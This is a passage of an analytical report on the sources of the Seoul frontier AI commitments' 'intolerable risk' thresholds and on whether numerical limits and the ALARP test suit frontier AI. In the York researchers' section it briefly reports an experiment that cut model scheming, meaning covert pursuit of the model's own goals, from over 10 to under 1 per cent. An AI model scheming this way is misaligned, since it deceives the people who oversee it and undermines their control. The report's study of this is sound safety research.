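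The laboratory model may also explain why the Seoul thresholds can be read both as triggers and as limits on residual risk. Proper containment lets a laboratory work with a deadly virus but doesn't make the virus less deadly, so a biosafety level is a trigger for precautions. The drafters seem to have combined this kind of trigger, from responsible scaling, with a limit from general risk management, without saying how the two fit together.

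Responsible scaling had some British as well as American influences. METR's post cites a speech by Donelan among earlier discussions of the idea. Anthropic credited METR for advice, and wrote that its policy was also in the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government's request for company policies, Anthropic welcomed the government's advocacy of the idea and added that "this motivated" it to publish its own policy. "This" could refer to the government's advocacy, or to Anthropic's wish, stated in the previous sentence, to see other developers adopt such policies.

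Influence therefore ran in both directions between the British government and the companies. But the influence that METR and Anthropic acknowledged came from recent AI policy, and they didn't link it to HSE. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, which accompanied DSIT's paper, likewise called responsible capability scaling "a new framework" that several companies were already putting into action. Governments often describe policies as new, but an official who saw this one as an application of British safety doctrine had an obvious opportunity to say so.

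### NIST, ISO and the EU's AI Act

Responsible scaling doesn't account for all of the Seoul text's wording. The text also uses the language of general risk management, some of which appears in guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), an excerpt from its voluntary framework for AI, defines "risk tolerance" as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, and where no established guidelines exist, it leaves organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

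Each company sets its own thresholds under the commitments. This is one of their most important features, and NIST matches it better than HSE does. HSE starts from what society will tolerate, whereas a company that follows NIST starts from its own objectives, although laws and the policies of others may influence the result.

The promise to stop also has a precedent in NIST's advice. NIST recommended that if a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", for instance because catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease safely until the risks can be sufficiently managed. Paragraph IV of the Seoul text also covers both development and deployment. However, NIST's advice was only a recommendation and set no thresholds in advance.

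The term "residual risk" need not have come from HSE. HSE uses it, but so does NIST, which takes its definition, the risk remaining after treatment, from a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's general standard on risk management also fits the procedure in paragraph IV better than HSE's doctrine does. As GovAI's paper describes it, an organisation whose estimated risk is above the threshold adds safety measures and then assesses the risk again. In the simplest version, it may choose any measures that bring the risk below the threshold and then proceed. HSE would also ask whether a further reduction was reasonably practicable.

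The EU's AI Act uses "unacceptable risk" for a category of banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The Act is a better explanation than HSE doctrine for why people in AI policy were used to a top category of risk that calls for a ban. It explains little else in the commitments, because it bans particular uses of AI, whereas the Seoul thresholds apply to models and leave room for safeguards.

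### Arms control and the word "intolerable"

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop paper, links thresholds of intolerable risk to sources other than British doctrine, namely humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines treat some risks as categorically intolerable, so they prohibit the weapons instead of managing the danger.

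The summit documents give some support for this. The companies agreed to align their thresholds with relevant international agreements, and the governments' statement, as the UK Government summarised it, refers to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. Arms control explains these references, and the choice of weapons as a leading example, better than HSE doctrine does. But the Seoul text allows a company to release a dangerous model if it adds good enough safeguards, while a weapons treaty doesn't allow a country to keep nerve gas on that condition. The workshop paper also came two years after the summit, so it is evidence of how researchers later understood the idea, not of what the drafters had read.

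Other later uses of the word have the same problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, takes "intolerable" from the Seoul commitments, so its title isn't separate evidence of a link with HSE.

The word itself is the best remaining evidence for HSE, because the other sources tend to use different words. METR wrote "too dangerous" and "unacceptably high", while NIST, the EU and DSIT's advice on scaling all used "unacceptable". The drafters chose "intolerable" although "unacceptable" was more common in AI policy. One possible explanation is that a British official knew HSE's work. Another is that the word came from NIST's "risk tolerance", since in ordinary English a risk that exceeds someone's tolerance is intolerable. The drafters may also just have wanted a strong word.

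The strength of the word "intolerable" as evidence of HSE's influence depends mainly on how likely drafters were to choose it without HSE's doctrine in mind. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there was initially a 20 per cent chance that the drafters had the doctrine in mind. Suppose also that they had a 50 per cent chance of writing "intolerable" if they did, and a 10 per cent chance if they didn't. The word then raises the chance that they had the doctrine in mind from 20 to about 56 per cent.

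The absence of the ALARP duty is evidence against a British source. If drafters with HSE in mind would have left out ALARP 40 per cent of the time, and other drafters would always have left it out, the chance that the wording came from HSE falls to 1 in 3. It falls to 1 in 7 if other drafters also had a 30 per cent chance of writing "intolerable", because it is a natural word for a catastrophe. Either estimate is defensible, so the word alone can't settle whether the wording came from British doctrine.

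### Grading the word, the structure and the duty

The commitments don't refer to HSE, and no drafter is known to have named it as a source. There is therefore no explicit citation, which would be the clearest grade of derivation. The evidence for the other three grades differs between the word, the structure and the duty.

The word "intolerable" may have been borrowed from British doctrine, but this is unproven. The British government had the opportunity to introduce it, and the word was an unusual choice in AI policy. But nothing in the text marks it as HSE's technical term rather than the ordinary adjective. The text doesn't contrast "tolerable" with "acceptable", and it never uses "reasonably practicable". The default explanation is still that the word was chosen independently, although the case for borrowing is stronger here than anywhere else.

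The evidence suggests that the structure of the commitments arose independently of HSE's doctrine. The commitments have a counterpart only to the top one of HSE's three regions, and most risk policies have an upper limit of that kind. The details of the limit match the company policies of 2023 and DSIT's paper much more closely than HSE's doctrine, so those are likelier sources. Anthropic credited American biosafety standards for its levels. The British government probably contributed substantially to the structure, but through its work on responsible scaling.

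The ALARP duty is the easiest element to assess. DSIT's paper shows that the government knew of the test and was willing to suggest it to AI companies, but the commitments they signed don't contain it, so they can't have taken it from HSE.

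## Numerical limits for AI risk: what was left out and who wants it back

The Seoul commitments give no figure for how much risk is too much. A company can treat a 1 in 10 yearly chance of catastrophe as intolerable and a 1 in 100 chance as fine without contradicting the text. The commitments also lack a lower boundary, the level below which HSE usually stops pressing for improvement. And they don't distinguish the risk to one person from the risk of an event that kills many.

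The footnote on thresholds allows companies to use "estimates of risk", but they have mostly described capabilities instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies the right danger but is too loose to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published an authoritative, generally accepted set of the thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul to work on.

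The difference between individual and societal risk matters even more for AI than for a chemical works, because the victims could be anywhere. Suppose that once a year an attack using an AI model killed 1,000 people at random out of the world's 8 billion. Each person's yearly risk of dying this way would be 1 in 8 million, well below HSE's lower boundary of 1 in a million, so on individual risk alone the attacks would count as broadly acceptable. A useful limit for AI therefore has to cover events that kill many people at once.

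### Extending HSE's criterion for large accidents

HSE's criterion for such events is a single point: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. Read literally, this sets the same ceiling for an accident that kills 50 people and one that kills everybody. The simplest extension lowers the permitted frequency in proportion as the number of deaths rises:

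permitted yearly frequency = 0.01 ÷ number of deaths

HSE never proposed this extension. It doubted whether even its single point was valid for a burst dam, let alone for a technology used worldwide. The formula also assumes how fast the permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. The table compares the formula with a steeper line, where the frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, and a flatter one, where it falls with the square root. All three lines pass through HSE's point.

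| Deaths | Inverse proportion | Steeper line | Flatter line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 700,000 |
| 8 billion (everyone alive) | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 130 billion billion | 1 in 63 million |

If the permitted frequency of an event is inversely proportional to the number of deaths it causes, the expected number of deaths stays at 0.01 a year, or one a century, for events of any size. A steeper line makes sense for people who think one disaster is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, or who count the future generations that extinction would prevent. The flatter line is hard to defend because it permits more expected deaths as events get larger, reaching about 127 a year for an event that kills 8 billion people.

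No experiment or accident record could confirm that a risk is below 1 in 800 billion a year, and in practice a limit that low would ban any project with a credible path to extinction. HSE's limit on individual risk for members of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. If an event kills everyone, each person's risk equals the probability of the event, so this limit would permit a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction. The second limit is 80 million times more lenient than the first, so a proposal to apply "the HSE standard" to AI is ambiguous unless it specifies which one.

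### Borrowing a figure from other industries

Anderson-Samways and colleagues took their proposed AI limits from the 2016 survey by Flamberg and others. For events that kill 1,000 people or more, the highest risk regulators tolerated ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. "Broadly acceptable" levels were generally about a hundred times lower.

The most lenient figure was HSE's from 1991, which the International Maritime Organization still uses for some purposes. The strictest was a Czech rule for hazardous facilities, which may be unrealistic for many of them. HSE later made its figure ten times stricter, according to Anderson-Samways and colleagues. That would put it at 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths. Extrapolating from HSE's single point by inverse proportion gives exactly the same figure, so somebody seems to have made that extrapolation before.

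The researchers wanted to attach these figures to Anthropic's AI safety levels. The fourth level would begin within the range of maximum tolerances, and the third at a risk a hundred times lower. A company that chose 1 in 10,000 for the fourth level would start the third at 1 in a million. For catastrophes with 10,000 or a million deaths, the limits would fall in proportion.

They thought Anthropic's own thresholds at the time were probably much more lenient. Anthropic had tentatively set the fourth level at the point where AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that, without help from AI, the yearly chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people was above 1 in 100. If AI had to match that risk before the fourth level applied, the threshold would be a hundred times higher than the most lenient industrial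 limit.

A relative threshold like this also moves with its baseline. If advances in biotechnology raised the ordinary risk to 1 in 10, AI could add another 1 in 10 before crossing the threshold. A company could also choose whichever published baseline suited it. The researchers therefore preferred an absolute limit on the risk AI adds, such as 0.01 percentage points a year.

Their range spans a factor of a million, which is too wide to settle what that limit should be. Other precedents also vary widely. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British rules on transporting dangerous substances put the unacceptable level at 1 in 10,000 a year, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels put it at 1 in a billion. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects such figures, lists targets for a large release from a nuclear reactor, from 1 in 100,000 a year in the United States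 to 1 in 10 million in France. A company that may choose its own precedent has an obvious reason to choose a lenient one. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recognised this and wanted a government or industry body to set the final figures.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common limits from the thresholds that AI companies have already proposed. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, it converts these thresholds into expected harm, the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity. This would let outsiders compare companies and perhaps eventually enforce a limit. But the method starts from what companies already accept, so it has the same weakness as HSE's limit for workers. Using expected harm also assumes, as the inverse-proportion line does, that only the average number of deaths matters.

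### Using a limit to choose capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of GovAI suggest a more modest role for numbers. They regard a risk threshold as better in principle than a capability threshold, because it refers to the harm itself. But tests of what a model can do are much more reliable than estimates of the harm it will cause. They therefore recommend that companies set a limit on risk, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities.

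Suppose, using invented figures, that the limit on the added yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 100,000. Twenty groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A model that only summarises textbooks raises each group's chance by 1 per cent, which adds 1 in 500,000 to the yearly chance of an attack and is within the limit. A model that can diagnose laboratory mistakes triples each group's chance, which adds 1 in 2,500, forty times the limit. The company would therefore make laboratory troubleshooting a capability threshold and require safeguards that remove at least 97.5 per cent of the added risk.

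GovAI's researchers want the limit to "inform" such decisions, not "determine" them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could still leave its capability threshold unchanged if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or the capability had large benefits. This is sensible while estimates are unreliable, but it lets the company overrule the limit whenever the result is inconvenient. The researchers expect companies to rely more on the limit as estimates improve.

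Whoever sets a limit must also decide which risks it covers. US rocket launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. An AI company that applied the same limit separately to each of ten kinds of attack would permit a total risk ten times that limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that companies' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often leave out how to add them up.

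GovAI's researchers suggest that a limit on harm within 12 months would fit the business calendar, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A limit on the risk that a model adds also depends on whether the baseline includes competitors' models. If it includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company can justify a reckless release by predicting that others will be reckless too.

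### Cautious thresholds without numbers

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, sets cautious thresholds in words because good estimates are lacking. It recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds and covers eight kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, discrimination and mass unemployment. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals.

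The Berkeley researchers build in a margin of safety. For a model whose weights will be published, for instance, they suggest a threshold about halfway to a human expert's ability, because the developer can't withdraw the model later. They also suggest comparing the threshold with the upper end of an estimate's range and not just its average. Suppose a trial finds that a model improves novices' performance by 8 per cent, with a range of 2 to 14 per cent, and the threshold is 10 per cent. The upper end is above the threshold, so the developer would need a larger trial before it could call the model safe.

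They don't say where the numerical thresholds should be. Their templates for more precise versions leave an "x%" and a "y%" for someone else to fill in. They define a "substantial" increase in risk only as one greater than a detectable increase, so two evaluators could easily disagree about what qualifies.

Part of the reason is that the Berkeley researchers define intolerable risk broadly. HSE's figures count only deaths, whereas the Berkeley definition includes harm to human rights, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". No single scale could measure all of these. On benefits, however, the researchers are as strict as HSE is about its top region. They think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, and would let regulators weigh benefits only at lower levels of risk.

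### What 166 experts wanted

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked specialists about most of these choices. They invited 379 people from academia, government, business and civil society in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings relevant to numerical limits.

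| Statement, in brief | Average |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a problem | 1.23 |
| There should be a threshold for broadly acceptable risk | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
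| Limits from other industries may not be applicable to AI | 0.82 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Limits from other safety-critical industries should help justify those for AI | 0.61 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts favoured all three of HSE's regions, including the two that the Seoul commitments lack. They were less keen on making thresholds numerical. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed with this, the highest share of neutral answers to any statement. They most firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds, which the Seoul text in effect allows. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and the people affected (1.08).

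They were less consistent about how many thresholds to have. They supported an upper and a lower one when asked about each separately, but were neutral (0.02) on whether there should be two tiers. Some may have wanted more than two tiers, an option that got modest support (0.50).

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. They didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have nudged people towards agreeing. About 50 of the 166 respondents didn't finish, and the questions about tiers came after the halfway point. Schuett had also co-written GovAI's paper, and many of the survey's statements correspond to options in that paper, so the survey doesn't show what experts would have proposed unprompted. Respondents from companies were less enthusiastic than others about deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk (−0.08 against 0.70).

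### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Koessler and colleagues favour numerical limits, but they think the main objection is that nobody can reliably estimate the risk from frontier AI. If so, we learn little by comparing an estimate with a limit. There are few past incidents to study, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about terrorists and weak points in society.

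Experience alone can't show whether the risk of a rare disaster is below a numerical limit. Ten years without an AI-assisted attack that killed 1,000 people would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about three a decade. That rate is 30,000 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year.

Nuclear engineers also have few accidents to learn from, so they estimate risk by combining the failure rates of a plant's parts. At a session that the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD held during the Paris summit, some participants warned against comparing AI with nuclear power because AI is new, changes constantly and has so many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss numerical limits for it. That reply has some force, but a pump does one job and can be tested on its own, whereas an AI-enabled attack depends on people who adapt to the defences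 they meet.

Researchers have since begun to build similar models for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a danger into scenarios and estimates how often someone attempts each one, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm would follow. The analyst compares the result with an estimate for the same scenario without AI. Benchmark scores, which measure a model's performance on standard tasks, serve as evidence of how much the model helps at each step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its tentative results use figures from a panel of human experts and, as an experiment in saving time, from language models simulating experts.

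By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* had applied the approach to biological weapons as well as cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are the more promising case because they happen often enough for analysts to check some of their predictions. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no relevant history of people losing control of an AI system, and that harms such as discrimination are difficult to express as an estimate at all. They describe the field as nascent compared with other safety-critical industries, and warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

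A poor estimate can still be good enough for some decisions. In the example above, the added risk from the model that could diagnose laboratory mistakes was forty times the limit. If the analysts had overestimated that risk tenfold, it would still be four times the limit and the model would still need safeguards. If they had overestimated it a hundredfold, the model would need none. Numerical estimates are therefore most useful when the risk is far from the limit, and a company shouldn't rely on them alone in a close case.

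### Who does the estimating

Even if good estimates were possible, a company would have reason to produce low ones. A numerical limit makes this worse in one way, because everyone can see which result would let the model go ahead. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues for far more caution about human extinction than about the collapse of a skyscraper, but opposes regulation that calls for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

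Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest dividing the work among several assessors, which would prevent anyone from steering the final figure. One assessor would judge how much a model helps an attacker to think of a biological weapon, another how much it helps to obtain the materials, and others the later stages.

This protects against deliberate manipulation but not against assessors all being too optimistic. Suppose five assessors each put the chance of success at their stage at 10 per cent. Multiplied together, their estimates give an overall chance of 1 in 100,000. If the true figure at each stage is 20 per cent, twice what each assessor estimated, the overall chance is about 1 in 3,100, or 32 times higher.

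A limit fixed in advance does remove another temptation, which is to estimate the risk honestly and then decide that whatever was found is acceptable. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company can call the risk acceptable only by changing the estimate or the limit, and outsiders can object to either change. This works only if the company publishes its reasoning and somebody has the expertise to check it.

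In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that leaving out numerical limits is no more modest than including them. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster, they reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities. Yet each company proposed to keep building more capable models, so it must have believed that the remaining risk was low enough.

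Collman and colleagues found this hidden confidence in the wording. Anthropic wrote that its standard protections were appropriate for all its current models, when it could only have known that it believed they were. Several companies also treated a test result as an upper limit on what a model could do, although a test only establishes a lower limit. The frameworks also concentrated on dangers that someone had already identified. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the chance that they have missed a danger altogether, and to publish a number "even if that number is itself a guess".

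Critics would attack such a guess. Collman and colleagues reply that inviting criticism is largely the point, since nobody can correct a belief that a company keeps to itself. This is a convincing argument for publishing estimates but a weaker one for a binding limit, because a company could adjust a guess about unknown dangers until it met the limit. The frameworks they reviewed were dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and Anthropic's newer Risk Reports address part of their complaint.

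### A technology with many uses

Another objection is that AI models are like electricity. People use both for countless purposes, and the supplier can neither foresee all the consequences nor take responsibility for them. A limit on the total harm from a model would make its developer answerable for every fraud and bad decision in which the model played some part.

Koessler and colleagues accept this but think it shows only that a regulator has to specify which harms count. Courts face the same problem, and don't hold people liable for everything they help to cause. A limit could cover single events that cause large-scale harm, unless another company adapted the model and could be held responsible instead. It could leave out indirect effects, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. That would exclude several of Berkeley's eight categories, so the people who want limits don't agree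 on what to limit.

GovAI's and Berkeley's researchers also disagree about benefits. The same model may help one person design a drug and another a poison, and GovAI's researchers would allow a higher limit where the benefits are greater. Under Berkeley's rule, no benefit, however large, could raise the limit for an intolerable risk. Shipping regulators have a method for tying limits to benefits. They worked out from aviation how much economic benefit society expects for each expected death, and applied that ratio to ships. But they measured the benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

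### Whose values set the limit

The last objection is that people disagree about the judgements behind any limit: how much to spend to save a life, how much future generations matter, and how cautious to be when the evidence is thin. A number can hide these disagreements. At the Paris session, participants warned that a probability looks like a technical finding, so people forget that somebody chose it.

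Companies already make these judgements, though, because releasing a model means accepting some chance of disaster on everyone's behalf, whether or not they have calculated it. Koessler and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is a reason to start the discussion early, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to settle it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces a similar view to Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who held that the level of risk a society accepts depends on public attitudes as well as science.

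Parliamentary discussion of Canvey Island gave HSE's accident criterion some legitimacy, and AI has had no equivalent. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI systems, and calls for public deliberation on what they should be. It also points out that many uses of AI have no accident record and no settled public view, so the deliberation would have to create a consensus before anyone could express it as a number. HSE, which had statistics on dangerous jobs, didn't face this difficulty.

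## Would ALARP work for frontier AI?

Even if governments agreed on a numerical limit for AI risk, a company would still need to know how far below the limit it has to go. The Seoul commitments require only that the company stay below the limit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies may each add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that each company's model adds 1 in 12,500. A new monitoring system would halve that added risk for £100,000 a year. If only the first company buys it, both have still kept their Seoul commitments, because both were already under the limit.

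Under ALARP, the second company would be in breach. The system would prevent 0.04 expected deaths a year, worth £80,000 at £2 million per death. With a gross disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend up to £800,000. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, with a factor of 1, the company could refuse.

A ceiling alone also lets a company increase its risk. If the first company found that its new system worked well, it could remove older safeguards until its risk was back near the limit. British regulators usually reject that kind of reverse ALARP argument. A company just under a limit also has little room for error. If the second company's true risk is a third higher than its estimate, it already exceeds the limit.

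The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this last problem by requiring a safety margin, although Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often leave one out. But a margin only lowers the risk ceiling, and doesn't oblige a company already below it to buy even a cheap safeguard. The main argument for a ceiling alone is that a company knows when it has done enough, a certainty that nuclear operators complain they lack.

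### When the possible harm seems unlimited

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that ALARP can help with a problem in assessing catastrophic risk. If a model could end humanity, the severity of the harm seems infinite, and so does the risk, however small the probability. A careful developer and a careless one would then have the same estimated risk.

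ALARP avoids the need to judge the total risk by focusing on the next safeguard. The "risk owner", the York researchers' term for the dutyholder, considers whether the effort and expense of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If so, it may deploy the model.

They sketch how this might work for chemical and biological weapons. A developer can't remove every dangerous fact from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. It then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In an experiment the researchers mention, OpenAI and Apollo Research used this second technique to reduce scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own goals, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. An ALARP inspector would ask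 how much it would cost to reduce the remaining scheming further.

Assessing each additional safeguard separately is useful, but it doesn't remove the problem of infinite harm. If extinction is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable, and no cost can be grossly disproportionate to it. The company would have to adopt every safeguard that reduced the probability at all. It can use ALARP to decide when it has done enough only if it treats the harm as finite or judges what is practicable without calculating costs and benefits.

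### What the sum gives

The calculation is simple when the harm is finite. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths amounts to one expected death a year. At £2 million per death and a disproportion factor of 10, a company would have to spend up to £20 million a year to remove that risk. If the event would kill a million people, at the same probability, the limit rises to £2 billion a year.

The table shows what happens if the probability is wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

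| Deaths | True chance 1 in 10 million | True chance 1 in 10,000 | True chance 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £20,000 a year | £20 million a year | £20 billion a year |
| 1 million | £2 million a year | £2 billion a year | £2 trillion a year |

An error of that size is quite possible, because errors at successive stages of an attack multiply. If the estimates for five stages are each wrong by a factor of four in the same direction, the combined estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,024. Changing the disproportion factor from 10 to 1 makes only a tenfold difference. For AI, then, the estimate of probability matters much more than the lawyers' dispute about the word "gross".

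Some decisions are clear even with this much uncertainty. A safeguard that costs £5,000 a year and halves the risk is worth having in every cell of the table. One that costs £50 billion a year is worth having only if the true chance is near 1 in 10 and the event would kill a million people. Under HSE's scheme, though, an operator would never reach this calculation for the right-hand column, because a 1 in 10 chance is so far above the limit for large accidents that the operator would have to reduce the risk or stop.

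### The lack of established good practice

Most British dutyholders avoid such calculations by following good practice, but frontier AI has little good practice to follow. Feakins and colleagues point out that in other industries, regulations and standards specify what a safe system has to do. AI companies' own frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues criticised for vague wording, are a poor substitute. Companies also use thresholds differently. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some treat a model reaching one as a reason to stop, while others treat it as a trigger for particular safeguards.

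British regulators already have a procedure for technology that has no established good practice. They start with the safest option and make the dutyholder justify each step down from it. Ziosi and colleagues describe an international guide on safety standards under which designers should first remove the hazard, then add guards, and rely on warnings and instructions last.

For biological weapons, a developer would first leave dangerous material out of the training data, then filter the model's answers, and rely on terms of use last. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that leaving material out can prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. It also costs money, is error-prone and can lower the quality of the data. Under ALARP, a developer that skipped this step would have to show that these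 drawbacks were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An inspector could demand that explanation today, without a list of approved practices.

Good practice would also build up over time, because once one company had shown that a safeguard works at a bearable cost, its competitors would struggle to call it impracticable.

### Costs under competitive pressure

The company that weighs a safeguard's costs against its benefits also wants to release the model. Suppose a safeguard is worth £20 million under the test and costs £1 million to build, but delays the release by two months. The company says a competitor would take £300 million of its sales in that time. ONR lets nuclear operators count profit lost while a plant is shut as a cost, so an AI company could argue for the same treatment and refuse the safeguard.

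However, the company would lose most of the £300 million only because its competitor doesn't have to wait. If the law required both companies to add the safeguard, they would lose far less. ALARP would therefore work better as an industry-wide law than as one company's promise, although competitors in countries without the law would still be a problem.

Competition also lowers the estimated benefit of a safeguard if a company counts only the risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models. If five models would all give an attacker the same help, each company can say that its own safeguard would prevent almost nothing. All five may therefore refuse to add one, even though five safeguards together would prevent a lot of harm. Ziosi and colleagues compare this way of measuring risk to a principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than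 the existing state of the art. That principle protects people as long as the state of the art is safe, but each new AI release could make the baseline more dangerous.

British law counters dutyholders' bias by making them prove in court that they could not reasonably have done more. A regulator can also challenge their figures beforehand. Companies that adopted ALARP voluntarily would face neither check. Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators to set limits for a similar reason. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, which gives it less incentive to choose the level that is best for society.

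### Benefits to other people

The usual ALARP calculation compares the company's costs with the public's safety and leaves out the people who use the product. Suppose a filter on biology questions removes a risk valued at £2 million a year, or £20 million with the factor of 10. The filter costs the company £3 million in lost subscriptions, so ALARP requires it. But it also blocks legitimate researchers, who lose work worth £100 million, so society would be better off without the filter.

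A regulator could fix this by counting the losses that a safeguard imposes on users. Counting all the benefits of the model would be riskier, because a company could then cite a future cancer cure as a reason to skip almost any precaution. Fingleton's proposal for nuclear regulation, which would consider whether a measure prevents "a desirable activity", has the same weakness.

Koessler and colleagues think society should always consider benefits when it sets an upper limit. They read HSE's rule against pleading benefits as applying later, when someone uses the limit to judge a particular activity. On that approach, the value of medical research could affect the limit for AI, but a company whose model exceeded the limit could not appeal to that value again.

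### Extinction and the value of a death averted

Economists usually derive figures like the £2 million in these sums from what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, so they aren't the price of a person. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. This method doesn't work for extinction, because nobody can sensibly say what 8 billion people would pay to avoid dying together, and future generations can't be asked.

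Applying the figure anyway gives strange results. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, so companies would have to spend up to £16 trillion a year to remove it, several times what the British economy produces. If the yearly chance were 1 in 10 million, they would have to spend up to £16 billion a year.

ALARP was never meant to work alone. A ban or an upper limit has to deal with consequences that society finds too extreme to risk at all. Below that limit, a company can still ask what is practicable without putting a price on a death. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty. They mention an alternative from climate planning, robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures. The company should adopt a safeguard that looks worthwhile in nearly all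 of them. This is a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but it can't settle whether anyone should build the model.

### Pleading cost to justify a release

Feakins and colleagues write that a risk owner who finds further risk reduction grossly disproportionate might "deploy a system regardless". Taken alone, that would permit the release of a dangerous model because a safeguard was too expensive.

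If a model had a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths, the test would value removing that risk at £2 billion a year. If the only safeguard that could remove it cost £3 billion, and nothing cheaper would reduce it, the company could refuse the safeguard, release the model with the risk unchanged and still meet the test.

HSE's scheme prevents this, because an operator can argue that a safety measure costs too much only once the risk is below the upper limit. The York researchers cite HSE's 2001 document, but their short passage on ALARP doesn't mention that limit. The omission matters for AI because companies set their own limits. Adding ALARP to paragraph IV's promise to stop would strengthen the Seoul commitments, but replacing that promise with ALARP would commit companies to less than they agreed to in 2024.

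### A worked case with weld X-rays

Researchers, including HSE staff, have already applied ALARP to a much simpler AI model, a neural network that detects weld defects in X-ray images. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) defines model risk as the expected cost of using a model, which weights the cost of each outcome by the probability of the situation and the probability of the model's output in that situation. Under this definition, a model whose output nobody uses poses no risk beyond the cost of developing it.

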